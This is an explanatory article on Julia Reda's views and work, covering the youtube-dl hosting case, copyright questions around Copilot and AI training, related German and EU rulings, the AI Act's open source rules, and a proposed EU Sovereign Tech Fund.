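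The labels relied on a rule against bypassing effective technical protection for copyrighted works or helping others do so. YouTube hides the location of its video files with a "rolling cipher", and the labels argued that youtube-dl defeats it and so lets countless services copy their music. In *Music Industry v. Uberspace*, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) called the lawsuit "clearly frivolous". It replied that anyone can find the file with a few clicks in an ordinary browser, so the cipher was not effective protection. Journalists and human rights groups also use the program to preserve evidence before it is deleted. The GFF also argued that a host has to act only against obvious infringements, and that there was no obvious infringement in this case.

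The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for the labels in March 2023. Uberspace took the website down that August, after the labels deposited €20,000 as security, as heise online's *OLG Hamburg* reported. The appeal court confirmed the ruling in November 2024. According to heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*, the judges did not believe that an average user would open the browser's developer settings, filter the data for audio and shorten the right web address, so they considered the cipher effective. Journalists' use of the program made no difference, because people mainly used it to get round the protection.

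This part of the ruling is hard to fault, since a protection measure doesn't have to stop experts to count as one. The part about hosts is more worrying, because the court thought it enough for liability that Uberspace had realised it was operating at the limits of the law. A Hamburg court had accepted the cipher as protection as early as 2017, which supports the labels, but GitHub had taken legal advice on the same program under American law and decided to keep it. If a host is liable in such a disputed case, the safe course is to remove whatever anyone complains about. Uberspace's owner, Jonas Pasche, made this argument to TorrentFreak, whose *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’* reported that he was considering whether to take the case further.

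By then Reda had left control © for GitHub, where youtube-dl remained online. He still sits on the GFF's board.

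## What does Reda argue about AI and open source, and what does he do at GitHub?

In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had trained the model behind it on public code, much of it from GitHub. Some of that code carried copyleft licences such as the GPL, which let anyone use and change a program but require those who distribute a changed version to do so under the same terms. Copilot itself had no such licence, and GitHub planned to charge for it. Many programmers called this copyright infringement. Reda (2021) disagreed in an essay that July, while he was running control © and almost three years before he joined GitHub.

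### Why Reda thought Copilot was legal

Reda first considered whether AI training infringes copyright. Reading a book in a shop does not, but a computer has to copy a text to process it, and copying normally needs permission. The EU has allowed temporary technical copies since 2001. Otherwise, Reda wrote, people would need a licence to hear music through digital hearing aids. But text and data mining often requires a permanent collection of copies, which this exception did not cover, and academic publishers used the gap to stop researchers from analysing articles that their universities had paid for. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive closed the gap by allowing copying for text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out in machine-readable form. Reda concluded that anyone may copy GPL code for training, whatever its licence demands, because the law already allows it.

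For the United States, he relied too quickly on the Google Books case. The court in that case had approved a search engine that showed short extracts from books, which is different from a tool that writes new code.

Reda thought the snippets Copilot produces were unlikely to be original enough for copying them to infringe copyright. Nobody owns a line like "i = i+1", for example. He also rejected the idea that everything Copilot writes is a derivative work of its training data, which would have put it under the GPL. Copyright protects only what people create, so in his view a machine's output is not a work and cannot be a derivative work.

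Finally, he warned programmers against wishing for stricter copyright. Copyleft uses copyright to keep code open, but far more owners use copyright to keep their works closed, and any new right would help those owners too. If copyright covered AI output, a record label could train a model on its catalogue, generate every tune imaginable and forbid others to use them. Reda expected big technology companies to gain most from such a change, and gave Microsoft as an example.

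### Testing the argument on a function from Quake III

Readers replied by pointing to a function from the 1999 video game Quake III. It quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, which 3D games constantly need to calculate angles and lighting. The game's maker, id Software, had released the code under the GPL. That July, the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot reproducing the function word for word, including the swearing in the comments, and then adding the wrong licence. A company could accept this suggestion and sell it as part of a closed program.

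The copy made for training is probably legal. Under EU law, id Software would have had to opt out to prevent it, which might have been difficult. Reda's example of an opt-out was robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated visitors to a website, and only GitHub can edit that file on github.com. GitHub's terms of service may also permit the use, according to *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, a paper published by the Free Software Foundation. But uploaders can't give away rights they don't own by accepting those terms, and anyone may upload a GPL program.

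Reda's point about short snippets is weaker here. Copyright does not protect the mathematical trick, which is an idea, but id's programmers chose how to write the dozen or so lines and what to put in the comments. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that copyright can protect even eleven words of a newspaper article if they express the author's own creativity. A judge might still find that the function's purpose dictated most of the code.

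Reda's argument from authorship fails because id Software keeps its copyright in the function even if, as he said, Copilot gets none of its own. A photocopier isn't an author either, but its copies can still infringe. One reader asked what would stop him from training a model to repeat the Beatles' songs almost exactly and releasing the results into the public domain. Reda doesn't answer this in the essay. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, farnz (2022) made a distinction Reda had missed, that the EU exception covers what goes into a machine learning system but what comes out can still infringe.

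The company would therefore probably have to remove the function or publish its own code under the GPL. Copilot's terms made users responsible for the suggestions they accepted, as Clifford Chance's *Developers can now let an AI assistant write code for them* (2022) pointed out, even though Copilot didn't tell them where the code came from. The example doesn't refute Reda's warning about stricter copyright, but id Software wouldn't need a stricter law, because existing law already forbids copying.

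Such cases were rare. GitHub's own research found that about 0.1 percent of suggestions repeated existing code, according to TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub’s Copilot potentially infringing copyright*. A programmer who received a hundred suggestions a day would see one about every two weeks. But the essay dealt with a tool that suggested lines and short functions. Coding tools now write whole programs, so the defence that snippets are too short to matter applies to much less of what they produce.

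Other critics cared less about exact copies. In *GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, Tsai quotes Rian Hunter, who objected that Copilot didn't tell users the licence of the original code. In *GPLed code on github (given the copilot controversy)*, Boddie (2021) quotes a mailing list writer who complained that Reda looked at each snippet alone, even though all Copilot does is insert lots of them. Linux Magazine's *The Latest Challenge to Copyleft* raised the concern that Copilot would become a way to sneak copyleft code into proprietary programs.

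A programmer commenting under the essay would have preferred machine learning to count as fair use, but complained that GitHub had taken code people shared on the condition that it stayed open and turned it into a product for companies that keep theirs closed. This is an ethical objection, and Reda had acknowledged that one might find Copilot "ethically reprehensible". GitHub later added a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code, and a feature that shows where a match comes from and under which licence. This helps with attribution, but only for close copies.

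### What the courts have made of AI training

In 2024 Initiative Urheberrecht, the artists' alliance that had welcomed much of Reda's 2015 draft, published a study by the law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober. They argued that the TDM exception does not cover training generative AI. They also argued that training extracts the way a work is expressed as well as the information in it, and that anyone who offers such a model to the public also makes the works in it available.

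Reda answered them on Infojustice, a website about copyright policy. His best argument was that the EU's AI Act, adopted that year, obliges developers of general-purpose AI models to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. That obligation would make little sense if Article 4 didn't apply to training. He answered the objection that nobody in 2019 had foreseen today's AI by arguing that lawmakers had wanted to support innovation, which by its nature brings things that don't exist yet. He also asked how a model could make works available when rightsholders complain that they can't find out whether it contains their works.

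The rest of his reply was less convincing. He described the authors as "not known for legal analysis of copyright", though Dornis specialises in intellectual property. He also said that copyright doesn't protect syntactic information, which is true of grammar, but a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics has learned more than grammar.

German court rulings since then have partly supported each side. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption. LAION was building a dataset of almost six billion links to images, which companies then used to train image generators. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. The appeal court agreed in December 2025 and held that the general TDM exception also applied. A picture agency's terms had forbidden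 automated downloads, but they were written in ordinary English, which the judges did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The ruling supports Reda's position, although it concerned the making of a dataset, not the training itself.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had more success against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT return the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted that the exception covers copies needed to prepare and analyse training data. But it found that the model also contained the lyrics, and that these copies went beyond analysis and infringed copyright. It held OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal. By the same reasoning, a copy of the Quake function in Copilot's model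 could infringe copyright before Copilot had shown it to anyone. By contrast, the High Court in London had found a week earlier that an image generator stored no copies of its training pictures.

The publisher Like Company sued Google over a chatbot's summary of a news article, and in April 2025 a Hungarian court referred questions from the case to the Court of Justice. One question is whether the TDM exception permits training such a chatbot.

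According to FOSSA, a company that sells licence-checking software, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick announced in October 2022 that he was looking into an American lawsuit over Copilot. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI the next month. They alleged breach of their licences as contracts and violation of a rule against removing authors' names and licence terms from copies, rather than ordinary copyright infringement. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claims under that rule because the programmers had not shown Copilot producing identical copies of their code, but he let the claim for breach of licence go ahead. The programmers appealed. Attribution, which Reda's essay hardly discusses, thus became central to the case.

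### Open source in the AI Act

The AI Act also affects people who publish AI models for free. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) along with information about its architecture and use. The waiver doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. The Act's copyright rules still apply to open source developers, who need a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs and must publish a summary of their training data.

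GitHub had campaigned for this kind of relief. In a 2023 paper with Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others, it argued that programmers who publicly share AI components should not have the same duties as a company selling a finished product. One objection is that nobody can recall a published model if it proves dangerous, which is a reason for the limit on the most capable models. The paper appeared before Reda joined GitHub, and he seems to have said little in public about this part of the Act.

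### A European fund for open source maintenance

At GitHub, Reda's team lobbies the EU institutions where he used to work. It mainly campaigns for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund (EU-STF), which would use public money to maintain and secure widely used open source software. The money would go to the software's maintainers, whereas his budget proposal in the Parliament led to rewards for finding flaws.

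Reda described the problem in a July 2025 GitHub post, *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. Open source software is in 96 percent of all code bases and makes up 77 percent of the code in them. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds such software, surveyed more than 500 maintainers. A third were unpaid for this work but wanted to be paid, and another third earned some money from it but not enough to live on. A third of all respondents were the only maintainer of their project.

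Reda cites xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, as one example of the danger. Its overworked maintainer accepted help from a stranger, who earned his trust over more than two years and then hid a backdoor in the program. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor by chance in 2024, before it had spread widely.

Reda also cites an estimate by Harvard economists that open source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the world economy, roughly what companies would spend if each had to replace the open source software it uses. The economists estimate that writing it all once would cost about $4 billion, which is a better guide to the sums a fund would deal with.

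GitHub commissioned a study of the proposal and paid for it together with the Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, led the work. Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues thank Reda for his time and expertise in their acknowledgements, but *Funding Europe’s Open Digital Infrastructure*, a listing of the same study under Gates, Tridgell and colleagues, names him as one of nine authors.

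They consider two ways to set up the fund. The EU could create a central institution by law, which might raise more money and would certainly be more visible. Alternatively, a group of member states could start the fund themselves and apply for additional money from the EU. This would need no new law and would make it easier to keep the German agency's way of working. In both cases they want at least €350 million from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, or €50 million a year. The German agency invested about €23 million in 60 projects in its first two years.

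Reda's post lists seven criteria for the fund:

- Pooled financing: companies, governments and the EU pay into one pot, so that maintainers don't have to apply to dozens of funds.
- Low bureaucracy: applications and reports are short, and the fund approaches important projects itself.
- Political independence: it doesn't drop maintenance for whatever technology is fashionable.
- Flexible funding: individuals, non-profits and companies can all receive money, including those outside the EU.
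- Community focus: open source developers help to set the priorities.
- Strategic alignment: the work serves EU goals such as cybersecurity and competitiveness.
- Transparency: the public can see how the fund takes its decisions.

Mercedes-Benz, whose cars contain a lot of open source software, contributed a foreword to the study. Reda promoted the fund at two developer conferences in 2026, FOSDEM in January and FOSS Backstage in March.

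The plan is awkward because the public would pay for software that rich companies, including Microsoft, already use for free. Pooled financing is supposed to get them to contribute, but their contributions would be voluntary. Taxpayers may also ask why money for European sovereignty should go to a programmer in Nebraska. Reda answers that Europe relies on the software wherever its maintainer lives, which is surely right. It is less clear that money solves the problem of relying on a lone maintainer, since a grant doesn't by itself provide a second person who knows the code.

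### What Brussels has done with the idea

In an open source strategy published in June 2026, the European Commission accepted much of this diagnosis. It admitted that the €800 million allocated to open source under the current EU budget lacked a focus on long-term sustainability, and it promised a list of the software on which Europe most depends and an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to help maintain it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had asked for a European Sovereign Tech Fund, and in *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* it counted the new instrument as an answer to its requests.

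The funding is less certain. The Commission estimates that the whole strategy, including training, help for start-ups and much else, needs €2 billion over seven years from public and private sources. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package*, found that budget insufficient and called the €350 million for maintenance alone an "incredibly conservative" estimate. The think tank network CEP also considered the budget too small, according to Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever*. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) measures the instrument's success by the share of critical dependencies that receive active support, so a small grant to every project on the list would score 100 percent.

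A pilot of the EU-STF has begun, and it resembles the version led by member states. In October 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands launched the Digital Commons EDIC, a legal body through which countries can pool money and staff for shared software. The Sovereign Tech Agency is running the pilot with the EDIC and other partners, and the EU pays part of the cost. Until 30 November 2026, the agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* asked developers worldwide to name up to three projects that matter to them. The answers will help decide where the pilot invests.

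A fund of the size Reda wants depends on the next EU budget. In October, Scott (2026) reported in *EU's Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society* that governments hoped to agree on the budget by the end of 2026. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026) reported that leaders were still negotiating in late November. That equity fund is a separate plan to buy stakes in companies. The EU-STF's €350 million would be less than 0.1% of the €409 billion proposed for the European Competitiveness Fund, the part of the budget from which the Commission wants to pay for much of its technology policy.

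### Microsoft's interest

Microsoft owns GitHub and profits from Copilot, so Reda's employer gains if courts accept his view of AI training. He didn't adopt that view for GitHub's sake, since he had asked for a broad copyright exception for text and data mining in 2015 and defended Copilot in a 2021 essay, where he also warned against giving Microsoft new rights. Readers of his 2024 reply to Initiative Urheberrecht should still have been told that he worked for GitHub by then, but Infojustice introduced him only as a former member of the European Parliament.

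GitHub says that since 24 April 2026 it has also trained its models on what users of Copilot's individual plans type and receive, including code snippets, unless they opt out. Article 4 sets the same default, but here GitHub decides how the opt-out works.

Its interest in the EU-STF is more mixed. Microsoft builds on software that the fund would maintain, and many of the projects are on GitHub. But the Commission's strategy is partly directed against American companies like Microsoft. In it, the Commission complains that the EU spends €264 billion a year on mostly American proprietary products and services. The Commission wants Europe to be able to "fork" important projects, which means copying the code and developing it separately, and it plans to keep copies of critical source code in case Europe loses access to the original. It already runs its own code platform, with 1,280 repositories.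 Reda instead calls open source "the key to global economic collaboration" on the website for OpenForum Europe's study *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, and none of his seven criteria would require a maintainer to leave GitHub.
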